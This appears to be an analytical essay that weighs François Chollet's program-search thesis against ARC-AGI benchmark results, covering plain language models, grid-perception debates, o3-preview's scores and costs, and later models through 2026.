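# Predictions from the program-search thesis about the limits of language models, and how they fared

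## The program-search thesis and the ARC puzzles that test it

The program-search thesis holds that to solve a problem unlike any it has met before, a machine must build a new program on the spot by searching through combinations of simpler operations. On this view, memorizing more patterns is no substitute. The thesis's chief advocate is François Chollet, the AI researcher who created Keras, a software library for neural networks. Chollet laid the groundwork in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), before large language models (neural networks trained to predict the next piece of a text) dominated the field. In the June 2024 interview *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel questioned him at length about how the argument applies to these models.

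The 2019 paper also introduced a test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Most people find its puzzles easy, but for years almost every machine failed at them. Chollet and his collaborators now call the original set ARC-AGI-1. They have since added ARC-AGI-2, which has harder puzzles in the same format, and ARC-AGI-3, which uses interactive games instead.

### An ARC task, worked through

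An ARC task gives the solver a few example pairs of input and output grids, then one more input grid without its output. The solver has to work out the rule behind the pairs and draw the missing grid. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) describes the current format. A grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell holds one of ten values, which people usually see as colours. A task has at least two example pairs, with a median of three. The solver gets two attempts at each test grid (the 2019 rules allowed three), and an attempt counts only if the grid's size and every cell are correct.

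ARC-AGI-1 has 1,000 such tasks, written by people and each meant to follow its own rule. Four hundred are for training and another 400 form a public evaluation set. A semi-private set of 100 is unpublished, but it could leak because official testing exposes it to commercial models. The last 100 are fully private. The tasks require only what psychologists call Core Knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, small numbers, simple geometry and goals that children have by about age four. They don't require language or facts about the world. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%, and between them solved all 100.

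Here is an invented task, far smaller than most real ones, with 0 standing for an empty cell:

```
Pair 1             Pair 2             Pair 3
3 0 0    0 0 0     0 4 0    0 0 0     0 0 7    0 0 0
0 0 0 →  0 0 0     0 0 0 →  1 0 0     2 0 0 →  0 0 0
0 5 0    5 0 3     1 0 6    6 0 4     0 0 0    0 2 7
```

The rule is to turn the grid a quarter clockwise and then let the coloured cells fall to the bottom. To write that as a program one needs a domain-specific language (DSL), a small set of operations made for one kind of problem. Suppose the DSL has six, each of which takes a grid and returns a grid:

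- `turn` rotates the grid a quarter clockwise
- `mirror` swaps left and right
- `flip` swaps top and bottom
- `drop` lets every coloured cell fall as far as it can in its column
- `trim` cuts empty rows and columns off the edges
- `double` puts a copy of the grid to the right of itself

The rule is then the two-step program `turn`, `drop`. Applied to a new test grid, it runs like this:

```
Test input    after turn    after drop
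0 0 4         0 0 0         0 0 0
0 1 0         8 1 0         0 0 0
0 8 0         0 0 4         8 1 4
```

Finding a program from examples of its inputs and outputs is called program synthesis. The crudest method is blind search, which tries every program. Here it would first run all six one-step programs on the first input. None gives the right output, so it would move on to the 6 × 6 = 36 two-step programs. Only `turn`, `drop` reproduces the first output, and it also reproduces the other two. The search takes at most 42 trials, and the first example is enough to identify the program.

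Longer programs are harder to search for because choosing from *k* operations at each of *n* steps gives *k*ⁿ possible programs. Real tasks also need more than six operations. Chollet told Patel that people who approach ARC this way tend to use DSLs of 100 to 200 operations.

| Program length *n* | *k* = 6 | *k* = 100 | *k* = 200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 36 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 216 | 1 million | 8 million |
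| 5 | 7,776 | 10 billion | 320 billion |
| 10 | about 60 million | 10²⁰ | about 10²³ |

At a million programs a second, searching every five-step program built from 100 operations takes a little under three hours. Searching every ten-step program takes about three million years. These times are rough. Many sequences do the same thing (two mirrorings cancel out), so a clever search can skip some, but real operations often need extra settings, such as which colour to change, and these add to the total. Neither correction removes the exponential growth, which computer scientists call combinatorial explosion.

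Better candidate programs reduce the problem but don't eliminate it. Chollet and colleagues considered a method in which a language model writes candidate programs in Python and a computer checks each one against the examples. They estimated that reaching 85% would take about 100 million programs per task and cost millions of dollars for 100 tasks.

### Skill, and how fast a system acquires it

Chollet's case against language models starts from a definition of intelligence. In 2019 he criticized AI researchers for measuring their systems by skill at particular tasks, since developers can raise that skill as far as they like by building in knowledge of the task or adding training data. His extreme case was a lookup table that matches each new situation to the nearest one it has stored. With enough examples of one video game, the table would play that game well but be useless at a different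 one.

Intelligence, he proposed, is instead "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks", adjusted for the system's built-in knowledge, how much experience it had and how far the tasks differed from that experience. His formal version separates the intelligent system from the skill program it produces. The system receives situations and feedback from a task and produces a skill program, which then handles new situations on its own. The program's performance measures skill, while intelligence is a property of the system that produced it. If two systems have similar built-in knowledge, the more intelligent one needs less experience, on average, to reach a given level of skill. *PotARCin* (2026) applies this to ARC by treating the example pairs as the experience and the rule inferred from them as the skill. Three pairs are very little experience, and the test limits experience on purpose.

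Not everyone accepts this definition of intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a commentary in question-and-answer form, welcomes the definition but doubts that such a broad concept can be reduced to it. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) makes the sharper criticism that ARC may end up measuring aptitude for one class of puzzle. Chollet had already conceded much of this. He did not present the definition as the only correct one, and he listed among ARC's weaknesses that nobody had shown that a high score predicts anything outside the test.

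"Efficiency" is also ambiguous, which matters for judging results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, reports that systems with similar ARC accuracy differ in efficiency by more than a factor of a thousand, and takes this to vindicate Chollet's framework. But the survey compares systems by cost, while Chollet's central definition concerns how much experience a system needs, with computing and energy as possible alternatives. Brute-force program search, for instance, needs few examples but is very expensive to run.

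### Program fetching and program synthesis

In the 2024 interview, Patel gave Chollet a school problem about fractions of a class of 30 pupils, which models at the time solved easily, and asked why solving it was not reasoning. Chollet answered that the word "reasoning" covers two different procedures. In program fetching, a solver recognizes the type of problem, retrieves a stored solution template and puts in the new numbers. Most of what people learn at school is also program fetching. In program synthesis, the solver has no suitable template and must assemble a new one from parts of old ones. He thought that people combine the two all the time and that language models were more or less limited to fetching.

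His reason is the way such models learn. Training by gradient descent adjusts a network's numerical weights in many small steps, each of which reduces its error on the training data. The result, in Chollet's phrase, is a "big parametric curve" fitted to the data. Such a curve gives good answers close to the points it was fitted to, but there is no particular reason to expect good answers far from them. Chollet had called this local generalization, the ability to handle new cases of a familiar kind given dense examples of that kind. Above it he placed broad generalization, the ability to handle unforeseen situations across a whole family of tasks, and extreme generalization, the ability to handle tasks that share only abstract features with anything seen before. A bigger model can handle more cases, which makes it more skilful and useful, but on his account its generalization remains local.

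He granted that models do more than parrot. A model has a limited number of weights, so it must store its patterns in compressed form and build new ones out of old parts, which gives it some power to generalize. He became more categorical over time. In the 2019 paper he allowed that methods derived from deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) might one day generalize more strongly, but in 2024 he told Patel, "All you can do with this is local generalization."

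Patel offered an apparent counterexample to the argument. Google's Gemini 1.5, given a grammar book and a dictionary for a language with fewer than 200 speakers, could translate into it. Chollet supposed that the model had found the required template somewhere in its vast training data. Outsiders cannot easily confirm or refute this because they do not know what is in the data. His other reply was better. He argued that if models could write even simple new programs, they would solve ARC, whose solutions are short, but they did not. Much of the case therefore rested on ARC scores. High scores would not prove that a model synthesizes programs, since it might have trained on millions of similar puzzles, but they would remove the most public evidence that it cannot.

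Chollet proposed combining the two methods because each is strong where the other is weak. Knoop and Chollet (2024) compare them in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis*. (Mike Knoop, a founder of the software company Zapier, started the ARC Prize competition with Chollet.) Gradient descent finds an answer quickly but needs a great deal of data. Discrete search, which tries out combinations of separate operations, can learn from two or three examples, but there are too many combinations to try. In the hybrid, search forms the outer structure and a neural network provides the intuition about which combinations to try, much as a chess player calculates only the few moves that look promising.

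In the invented task above, a network might detect that the coloured cells rest at the bottom of every output and predict `drop` as the last step, which leaves six programs to try instead of 36. The reduction is greater for longer programs. If the network could narrow 100 operations to three plausible ones at each of ten steps, the search would cover 3¹⁰, or 59,049, programs instead of 10²⁰. But it would fail if the right operation at any step were not among the three.

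### Two techniques that complicate the picture

In June 2024 the familiar language models were plain, in the sense that they answered directly and their weights stayed fixed after training. Two departures from that pattern matter for what followed.

One is the reasoning model, which writes out its intermediate working, called a chain of thought, at length before it answers. Developers train it by reinforcement learning, which strengthens behaviour that led to a good result. OpenAI released the first prominent reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 and published little about how it was built. According to Knoop and Chollet, training scored o1's chains of thought, using formal checks for code and mathematics and human preferences elsewhere, and in use the model applies extra computing to searching and backtracking through its own reasoning. OpenAI's published curve showed accuracy rising with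 the logarithm of that computing, so each equal gain in accuracy takes several times more computing than the last. The amount of reasoning can vary enormously. *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) reports that on one ARC-AGI-1 task, Google's Gemini 3 Pro used 96 tokens (units of text, roughly word fragments) of reasoning and its Deep Think version used 138,000.

The other is test-time training, which briefly updates a model's weights on the examples of the task it has to solve. Three pairs are too few to train on, so the method first creates many more that obey the same rule, for instance by swapping colours in the invented task. The model trains on these, predicts the missing grid, and returns to its original weights before the next task. Jack Cole and Mohamed Osman pioneered this approach on ARC in 2023. At the end of 2024, Chollet and colleagues knew of no system that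 scored above 11% by predicting the output grid directly with frozen weights, while the best entries with test-time training scored above 50%.

### Three claims inside the thesis

People who argue about the thesis often treat it as a single proposition. It contains at least three, and they can come apart.

The most concrete prediction is that plain language models fail on novel tasks. Knoop and Chollet stated it most strongly in October 2024, when Chollet hypothesized that a language model's performance depends purely on how familiar the task is, and said that the model fails on even slightly novel tasks. Test scores can directly support or undermine this claim, provided that the tasks are new to the model.

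Another claim is that the missing ability is hard to add and needs a different kind of model. This was the main disagreement in the interview. Patel reported that his more optimistic friends also thought scaling was not enough, but expected reinforcement learning on successful reasoning traces to supply the rest relatively easily within a couple of years. Chollet's intuition was that "this whole System 2 architecture is the hard part", System 2 being the psychologists' term for slow, deliberate thought. Both men treated it as an empirical question. The claim could be false even if plain models fail at everything new, because the fix might be quick and leave the underlying network largely unchanged. OpenAI's o3, the reasoning model whose ARC-AGI-1 result came six months later, is the obvious case to examine.

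The remaining claim, that whatever succeeds will be doing program search, is the hardest to define precisely because its scope has always been broad. In the same interview in which he contrasted gradient descent with discrete search, Chollet described Cole's test-time training, which is gradient descent, as "effectively a form of program synthesis". He explained that DSL search and test-time training lie at opposite ends of one spectrum. DSL search combines a few simple operations in long and intricate ways, whereas test-time training makes shallow combinations of the millions of ready-made building blocks inside a language model.

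By January 2026 Chollet and colleagues had extended the idea further. They wrote that one can interpret a chain of thought as a program in natural language. They also counted CompressARC as program refinement. This system has 76,000 weights, trains from scratch on each puzzle, and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set without branching search. Grouping these methods together is reasonable, since they all adapt to the task at test time and a plain model does not. But the prediction that a system will adapt at test time is much weaker than the prediction that it will search over discrete programs, and a success that supports the first may count against the second.

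Chollet was commendably open to being wrong at the outset. In the 2019 paper, he called his claims about what an ARC solver would mean "highly speculative", said they might prove entirely mistaken, and expected progress on the test to settle the matter.

### How to score a prediction

Scoring a prediction fairly requires its wording, date, conditions and outcome. The wording is what the person said or wrote at the time, including any hedges, and later reinterpretations don't affect the score. The date is when he made the prediction, along with any deadline he gave. The conditions are any he attached, such as a ban on training with similar puzzles. The outcome is judged on the best evidence available, including official test results where they exist. Efficiency counts only if the prediction included it, so an inefficient success still refutes a flat statement that no success would come.

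Four verdicts are possible:

- **Borne out**: the condition held and events matched the wording, by the deadline if there was one.
- **Failed**: the condition held and events contradicted the wording. This can happen before a deadline, if the thing supposedly out of reach arrives early.
- **Not yet due**: the deadline lies in the future and nothing has settled the question.
- **Too vague to score**: the wording does not fix what would count as success or failure. The forecast by Chollet and colleagues that test-time training or a derivative "should become popular from 2026 onwards" is an example, since they gave no measure of popularity.

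A remark from June 2024 shows why such predictions are hard to judge. Patel asked Chollet whether, if the biggest model a year later scored 80% on ARC, he would accept that language models were on track to artificial general intelligence. Chollet replied that he was "pretty skeptical that we're going to see an LLM do 80% in a year". The date and number are clear, but he was expressing doubt rather than ruling it out, and he immediately added that it might happen. He also attached something like a condition, that one would have to look at how the model reached the score, because training on millions of ARC-like puzzles would still be memorization. He did not name a test set, which matters because public tasks are far more exposed to leakage than private ones. The meaning of "LLM" also became less clear by the end of that year. If the term covers only models that answer directly, the remark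 belongs with the claim about plain language models. If it also covers models trained to reason at length before answering, the remark is a forecast about how soon the missing ability would arrive.

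## Plain language models on ARC, 2020 to 2026

Chollet's most concrete prediction was that plain language models would fail on novel tasks, however large they grew. In the June 2024 interview, Patel had argued that each generation of models generalized better than the last, since GPT-2 could not do school mathematics and its successors could. Chollet disagreed, saying that GPT-4 was more skilled than its predecessors, and at a wider range of tasks, but had "the same degree of generalization". He accepted that bigger models learn new patterns from less data, but said a model "will fail" when given something truly new, such as an ARC puzzle.

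The prediction about ARC puzzles can be scored, at least roughly, but the phrase about degrees of generalization cannot be scored as it stands because nobody has a unit for measuring them.

### Scores up to 2024

Chollet summarized the record in ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (December 2024). On ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0 in 2020, GPT-4 scored near 0, and GPT-4o reached 5% in 2024. Brute enumeration of programs had scored "up to 50%" years earlier. He concluded that scaling up the approach of 2019 to 2023, with bigger models and more data, was not enough.

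The general picture is right, but the series makes it look starker than it was. ARC Prize's *Introducing the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* gives the 2024 baselines for three commercial models, along with icecuber, a program-search entry from the 2020 competition:

| System | Public evaluation set | Semi-private set |
|---|---|---|
| icecuber (program search) | 39% | 17% |
| Claude 3.5 | 21% | 14% |
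| GPT-4o | 9% | 5% |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8% | 4.5% |

Chollet's series follows only OpenAI's models and leaves out Anthropic's Claude 3.5, which scored 14% on the semi-private tasks, almost three times as high as GPT-4o. Claude 3.5 came within three percentage points of icecuber, a gap that means little on a set of 100 tasks. Its score was much further below the "up to 50%" that Chollet cited for search, but he did not say which search system or test set he meant. The 14% is also hard to reconcile with the 11% that Chollet and colleagues gave as the best result for direct prediction with frozen weights, unless they meant the fully private tasks.

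Chollet told Patel that language models may have memorized answers to the public tasks, because the tasks sit on GitHub as data files and the models train on GitHub. All three models did worse on the semi-private tasks, which is consistent with some memorization. But icecuber's score dropped the most, even though icecuber never trained on internet text. The semi-private tasks may be harder, or icecuber's author may have fitted his program to the public ones. The drop alone does not prove that the language models had memorized answers.

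Nor do these scores isolate the effect of size. GPT-3, GPT-4 and GPT-4o differ in their training data and in the tuning they received afterwards, as well as in scale, and OpenAI has not published the size of the later two. What the record supports is that four years of development, of which enlargement was a major part, took plain models from zero to somewhere between 5% and 14%. (GPT-4o scored far higher when Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Getting 50% SoTA on ARC-AGI with GPT*, had it write thousands of candidate programs per task, but that adds a search outside the model.)

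### Later models with reasoning switched off

ARC Prize kept testing models without reasoning after 2024. Its *Leaderboard* calls them "Base LLMs" and defines the category as single-shot use of standard models such as GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, with no extended reasoning. By March 2026, the ARC-AGI-1 chart also included Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1 with thinking set to "None", according to the copy in Longterm Wiki's *ARC Prize*.

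In mid-2025 the comparison still favoured Chollet. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* recommended Grok 3 mini, a small reasoning model from xAI, to people using plain models. At its low setting it was modestly more accurate than "much larger, and more expensive, pure LLMs". A little reasoning apparently improved accuracy on these puzzles more than a large increase in model size did.

Runs with reasoning switched off are weaker evidence about scale than the scores from 2024, because switching it off at test time does not undo the training for reasoning. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, appears on the chart both with and without a thinking budget. If reinforcement learning on long chains of thought has changed a model's weights, some of the benefit may remain when it answers directly. The model may also write out its working in the visible answer unless the instructions forbid it.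 GPT-4.5 would better test the effect of size alone, since it had no reasoning mode, but OpenAI has not disclosed its training data, which could include reasoning traces from other models.

Training on ARC-like puzzles is the other difficulty. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* describes laboratories tuning their systems to ARC's particular logic, and reports that the company Poetiq observed many models doing significantly worse outside the public tasks. The semi-private tasks offer only partial protection. ARC Prize monitors the gap between public and semi-private scores, and treats a narrowing gap as a possible sign that the semi-private set is becoming exposed or that models are overfitting to it.

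A low score from a later model still supports Chollet, because reasoning traces and ARC-like puzzles in the training data are more likely to help a model than to hurt it. A high score would show that a network can solve these puzzles without a long chain of thought, which would challenge a strict reading of his theory, but it would not show that size was the cause. People who believe in scaling could fairly object that no such score could support their view. Testing their view would require training several sizes of the same model on the same data, without reasoning traces or ARC-like puzzles, and testing them all on unpublished tasks. Commercial releases are not controlled experiments, and the newest ones may not produce a plain score at all. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) tested that model only at High and Max reasoning effort.

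### Whether the models could read the grids

Low scores support Chollet's explanation only if the models failed because the rules were unfamiliar. Patel suggested in 2024 that they might instead have failed because they could not process the puzzle's layout properly. He pointed out that a person sees coloured shapes, while the model gets a string of digits that would confuse a person too. He expected models trained on images from the start to do much better.

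The invented task from the previous section shows the difficulty. Its first input grid has the rows 3 0 0, 0 0 0 and 0 5 0. A language model receives them as one sequence, 3 0 0 0 0 0 0 5 0, usually with marks between the rows. To apply `drop`, the model must work out which digits share a column, but vertical neighbours are three places apart in the sequence. In a grid 30 cells wide, they are 30 places apart, with a separator after nearly every digit.

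Chollet had two replies. First, ARC grids are small and use only ten symbols, so, unlike photographs, they flatten easily into sequences, which language models process well. Second, he pointed to fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. A model fine-tuned on some ARC tasks copes well with small variations of them, so it can evidently read the grids and represent the solution programs. In his view, the remaining difficulty is that new tasks are unfamiliar. He called the performance of models trained on images an empirical question.

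The fine-tuning argument shows that a language model's architecture does not prevent it from reading a grid, but not that GPT-4o could read one without fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may teach the model to parse the format as well as to solve the tasks. "Small" is also relative, since a single ARC grid can have 900 cells.

Days after OpenAI announced o3, Mikel Bober-Irizar made the most detailed case for the reading explanation in *LLMs struggle with perception, not reasoning, in ARC-AGI*, written under the name anokas. He sorted the 400 public evaluation tasks by the total number of cells in their example grids and plotted how often each model succeeded. Models before o3 were very good at the smallest tasks but struggled above about 512 cells, while o3 struggled only above about 4,096. Most ARC tasks cluster around 1,024 cells, between those two limits. When a model's limit rises past that cluster,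 its score will jump even if its ability to infer rules has improved much less. He concluded that ARC may have understated the reasoning of earlier models and overstated o3's gain.

Larger tasks might have harder rules. To check, Bober-Irizar used data from H-ARC, a study in which about ten online workers attempted each task. People found some tasks much harder than others, but grid size did not predict which. He also took 39 tasks that OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini had solved and duplicated every row and column, which quadruples the number of cells and leaves the rule much the same. The model solved only 8 of the enlarged versions. When he had first repeated ARC Prize's tests at normal size, o1-mini solved 39 of the 57 tasks it had solved in the original tests. At that rate, it would have solved about 27 of the 39 enlarged tasks if enlarging them had made no difference, so chance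 variation between runs cannot explain the drop to 8.

The enlargement test can also be read in Chollet's favour. The 39 original puzzles were public, but the enlarged versions were new. If o1-mini had seen the originals or similar puzzles during training, enlarging them would have made them less familiar as well as bigger. Running the same test on unpublished small puzzles would distinguish between the two explanations.

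*LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus* reports that GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 especially straightforward tasks (26%) in text form, although Chollet put its overall score near zero. It also reports that the one-dimensional format strongly affected GPT-4's ability to pick out objects. In earlier work, Bober-Irizar and a colleague let LLaMA and GPT-4 attempt each task twice, once with the grid written out row by row and once column by column. Scores rose by up to a factor of two. Part of the gain may come simply from having a second attempt, but Bober-Irizar found that tasks which depend on columns became much easier in the column format. Difficulty reading the grids was clearly part of the problem, but it is less clear that it was most of it, since doubling GPT-4o's 5% score would still leave 90% of tasks unsolved.

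### Separating the rule from the drawing

A correct grid requires the solver to see the examples, find the rule and carry it out, and the usual ARC score cannot tell which step went wrong. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, asked models to state their rule in words as well as produce the grid. They used ConceptARC, a set of 480 simpler puzzles built around 16 concepts such as "inside and outside", and judged by hand whether each rule captured the idea the designers intended. The results below are for three reasoning models at medium effort, with access to Python:

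| Model | Correct grids, text | Correct grids, images | Intended rule, images |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 75.6% | 29.2% | 40.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55.0% | 6.9% | 14.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60.4% | 5.8% | 23.5% |

With images, every model found the intended rule more often than it drew the correct grid (four times as often for Gemini). The models often misjudged the size of the grid. Python helped o3 in particular, because o3 could use computer-vision software to inspect the picture. Without Python, o3 scored 77.1% on text and 5.6% on images. A score based only on finished grids can therefore understate how often models find the rule.

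But the same table is evidence against Patel's version of the objection. He expected pictures to help models and flattened digits to be hard for them, but these models did well with the digits and much worse with pictures. Wen, Wang and Bilal (2025) suggest that neither format is ideal because text destroys the two-dimensional layout, while images preserve it but can blur details when the patches into which a model divides a picture do not line up with the cells.

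Text also let the models take shortcuts. About 27% of o3's correct text answers came with a rule that was wrong or that worked for an unintended reason, against about 7% for people, although Beger and colleagues could not classify roughly a fifth of the human rules. On one task Gemini sorted shapes by size and then by the number that stood for their colour, though those numbers were meant to be arbitrary labels. Here, judging the models by their finished grids overstated how well they grasped the intended idea.

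None of this shows how many of plain models' errors come from misreading the grid and how many from failing to find the rule, because Beger and colleagues analysed rules only for reasoning models. They did run three plain models, GPT-4o, Llama 4 Scout and Qwen 2.5 VL 72B, and all scored much lower than the reasoning models on finished grids. The reasoning models did well with the same kind of text input, which is at least a hint that the format was not an absolute barrier. This is not conclusive, because a model that reasons at length can also copy out rows, count cells and check its reading as it goes.

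### Verdict

The prediction was **borne out** for plain models up to 2024. Even after successive generations of larger models, the best of ARC Prize's plain baselines scored only 14% on the semi-private tasks, far below the 80% that Patel had proposed as a mark of success. This verdict does not extend to the reasoning-off runs of 2025 and 2026, because the training of those models makes them a poor test of the effect of size. Chollet said that unfamiliarity was really the only reason plain models did badly on ARC, but the low scores do not establish this, and the effects of grid size and format make it unlikely.

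## OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024

In June 2024 Chollet told Patel that he was "pretty skeptical" that a language model would reach 80% on ARC within a year, though he would not rule it out. Knoop, in the same interview, did not expect anyone to win the ARC Prize that year, which offered $500,000 to the first team to reach 85%. He said, "My prior is that ARC is going to take years to solve." Patel pointed out that scores on other benchmarks had risen slowly as developers used more computing, then jumped to near 100%, and asked why ARC would not do the same once somebody had the general idea. Chollet replied that this was an empirical question.

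On 20 December 2024, OpenAI announced o3, and ARC Prize published the scores of an early version that it later called o3-preview.

### The test and its price

ARC Prize tested o3 on 100 semi-private tasks and the 400 public evaluation tasks, at two compute levels chosen by OpenAI. The model sampled 6 attempts per task at the lower level and 1,024 at the higher level.

| Task set | Samples per task | Score | Tokens in total | Estimated cost per task |
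|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 6 | 75.7% | 33.5 million | $26 |
| Semi-private (100 tasks) | 1,024 | 87.5% | 5.7 billion | $4,560 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 6 | 82.8% | 111 million | $167 |
| Public (400 tasks) | 1,024 | 91.5% | 9.5 billion | $1,900 |

The best of ARC Prize's plain baselines had scored 14% on the semi-private set. On the same tasks, o3 averaged about 56,000 tokens per sample at both compute levels, so the extra compute went to more attempts rather than longer ones. Using about 170 times as many tokens raised o3's score by 12 percentage points.

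Only the larger run scored above 80% on the semi-private tasks, and 100 tasks is a small sample. If the tasks are treated as a random draw from similar puzzles, the 95% confidence interval is about 80% to 93% for the larger run and about 66% to 83% for the smaller one. The score of 91.5% on 400 public tasks makes it less likely that the larger run was lucky, although answers to public tasks can leak into training data.

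The costs are estimates, because OpenAI never sold this version of o3. ARC Prize multiplied the number of tokens by the price of another OpenAI model, and has twice changed which model it uses. On launch day it estimated $6,677 for the 6-sample run on the public tasks. That is about $60 per million tokens, a rate that puts each semi-private task at about $20. ARC Prize gave no cost for the larger runs but disclosed that they used about 172 times as much computing. From that, the programmer Simon Willison estimated a cost of $1.15 million for the public set.

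In March 2025 ARC Prize switched to the price of o1-pro, roughly $600 per million tokens, which raised the cost of a semi-private task with 6 samples to about $200. In December 2025 it switched to o3-pro's price of $80 per million, which gives the $26 and $4,560 in the table. It seems not to have updated the $167 for public tasks, which still matches the o1-pro price and would be about $22 at the o3-pro price.

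The 6-sample result took first place on ARC Prize's public leaderboard because it cost less than the $10,000 limit. At the o1-pro price, the run on the semi-private tasks alone would have cost about $20,000, exceeding the limit.

### What OpenAI trained it on

OpenAI told ARC Prize that it had trained the tested model on 75% of the public training set (300 of 400 tasks) and gave no further details. ARC Prize labelled the result "tuned". It had not tested a version without ARC training, so it could not tell how much the 300 tasks had contributed to the score.

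The rules allowed training on the public training tasks, which exist to show solvers the format and the basic concepts they will need. The leading competition entries of 2024 also used them for training. An OpenAI employee said the ARC tasks were a tiny fraction of o3's general training material and denied that the company had separately tuned the final model on them.

If every ARC task has its own rule, training on three hundred of them cannot give a model the answers to the test. It can teach the model what the puzzles tend to involve, such as falling objects, repeating shapes and incomplete patterns. It may help more than that, since Chollet had admitted to Patel that the tasks overlapped somewhat, contrary to his intention. The training also makes the comparison with earlier models less fair, because nobody has reported that OpenAI deliberately prepared GPT-4o for ARC in the same way.

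The day after the announcement, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute wondered in *Did OpenAI Just Solve Abstract Reasoning?* (2024) whether o3 could do as well without training on ARC tasks. She had liked ARC because a solver was supposed to need no practice on the domain, only a few examples of each rule and, ideally, little computing. She thought the winning competition entries of 2024 had already abandoned all three conditions by generating extra training puzzles, multiplying the examples of each task and producing many candidate answers. As far as she could tell, o3 did not use extra puzzles or multiplied examples, but it had trained on ARC tasks and used a great deal of computing.

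### Computing, and the puzzles it missed

Mitchell wrote on the social network Bluesky that solving the tasks by "brute-force compute" defeated their purpose. She then softened the phrase, because a trained model generates each attempt and does not try possibilities blindly. She thought "heuristic search" a better description. (OpenAI has not disclosed how o3 produces its reasoning.)

The way the system combined its samples also counts against the phrase "brute force". As Mitchell understood it, the samples were independent attempts at the same prompt, and the system submitted the most common grid. A blind search needs a way to recognize the right answer when it appears. Voting has no such check, so it helps only if the model already produces the right answer more often than any other. Suppose that 30% of attempts at a task give the correct grid and no particular wrong grid appears more than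 10% of the time. With 6 samples, the correct grid gets about two votes and can easily lose by chance. With 1,024, it gets about 300 votes against 100 or so for its nearest rival, and practically always wins. If a wrong grid is the model's most common answer, taking more samples makes the system more likely to submit it.

The expense was still a fair criticism. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 a task. Chollet defines intelligence in terms of efficiency, and by that definition a system that costs thousands of dollars to run on a small puzzle is a poor example of intelligence. But his forecast was about a score and set no budget. In the announcement he also predicted that the price of such performance would fall dramatically "over the next few months and years".

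Even with 1,024 samples, o3 missed about 9% of the public tasks, which ARC Prize called straightforward for people. One task required the solver to draw lines between single blue squares and turn blue any rectangle that a line crossed. Chollet took failures like this as a sign of "fundamental differences with human intelligence". They may partly reflect grid size, as Bober-Irizar argued. Either way, they are evidence about how closely o3 resembled a person, and a forecast of 80% allows for failure on 20% of the tasks.

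### The o3 that OpenAI released

OpenAI released o3 to the public in April 2025 and confirmed that it was a different model from the one tested in December. *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (ARC Prize, 2025) reports that the released model scored 41% on the semi-private tasks at low reasoning effort and 53% at medium. At medium effort, it answered only 93 of the 100 tasks, and ARC Prize marked the other seven wrong. Even if it had answered all seven correctly, its score would have been at most 60%.

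At high effort, o3 answered only 37 tasks. It got 82% of those right, but they were not a fair sample. Faster answers were more often correct, and the tasks it never answered tended to be ones it also failed at weaker settings. ARC Prize therefore left the high-effort run off its leaderboard.

The drop from 75.7% to 53% does not measure the contribution of the ARC training, because the two models differed in too many other ways. The released o3 could process images, OpenAI had tuned it for chat and other products, and it had less computing power available when answering. OpenAI stated that it had not trained the released model directly on ARC, but some indirect exposure was likely.

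The 53% is more useful as a rough lower bound. A model with no direct ARC training scored nearly four times as high as the best plain baseline. It also scored well above typical systems with a single chain of thought, which ARC Prize found clustered around a ceiling of about 30%. Training on the 300 tasks may explain some of o3-preview's score, but probably not most of its lead over plain models.

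### From 87.5% to 98%

General commercial models later passed o3-preview at a small fraction of its price. *Addendum to ARC-AGI analysis (18 Nov ’25)* (2025) puts Google's Gemini 3 Pro at 75%, almost the same as the 6-sample run, for $0.49 a task. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose* that its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 98% at $0.52 a task. ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* lists four effort settings for Claude Opus 4.8, and in July 2026 ARC Prize verified the same score for Claude Opus 5 at both settings it tested.

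| Model | ARC-AGI-1 score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| o3-preview, 6 samples | 75.7% | $26 (revised estimate) |
| o3-preview, 1,024 samples | 87.5% | $4,560 (revised estimate) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75% | $0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, low effort | 88.0% | $0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, maximum effort | 92.5% | $2.33 |
| Claude Opus 5, high or maximum effort | 97.5% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98% | $0.52 |

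The size of the price drop depends on the estimate used for o3. The *Addendum* uses the $200 that ARC Prize listed at the time, which makes Gemini 3 Pro about 400 times cheaper. With the current estimate of $26, it is about 50 times cheaper. On either estimate, Chollet's forecast of a dramatic fall in price was **borne out** within eleven months.

By the autumn of 2026 the test no longer separated the leading models. AnotherWrapper (2026) lists eight models between 97.5% and 98.5%, with GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Fable 5 tied for the top score. The website collects benchmark scores, so it is weaker evidence than ARC Prize's own pages. On a set of 100 tasks, that one-point spread is about one task, and the scores roughly match those of the two people who tried the fully private tasks. ARC-AGI-1 had been close to its limit for some time. When ARC Prize reported the o3 result,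 it added that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could already score 81% on the fully private set.

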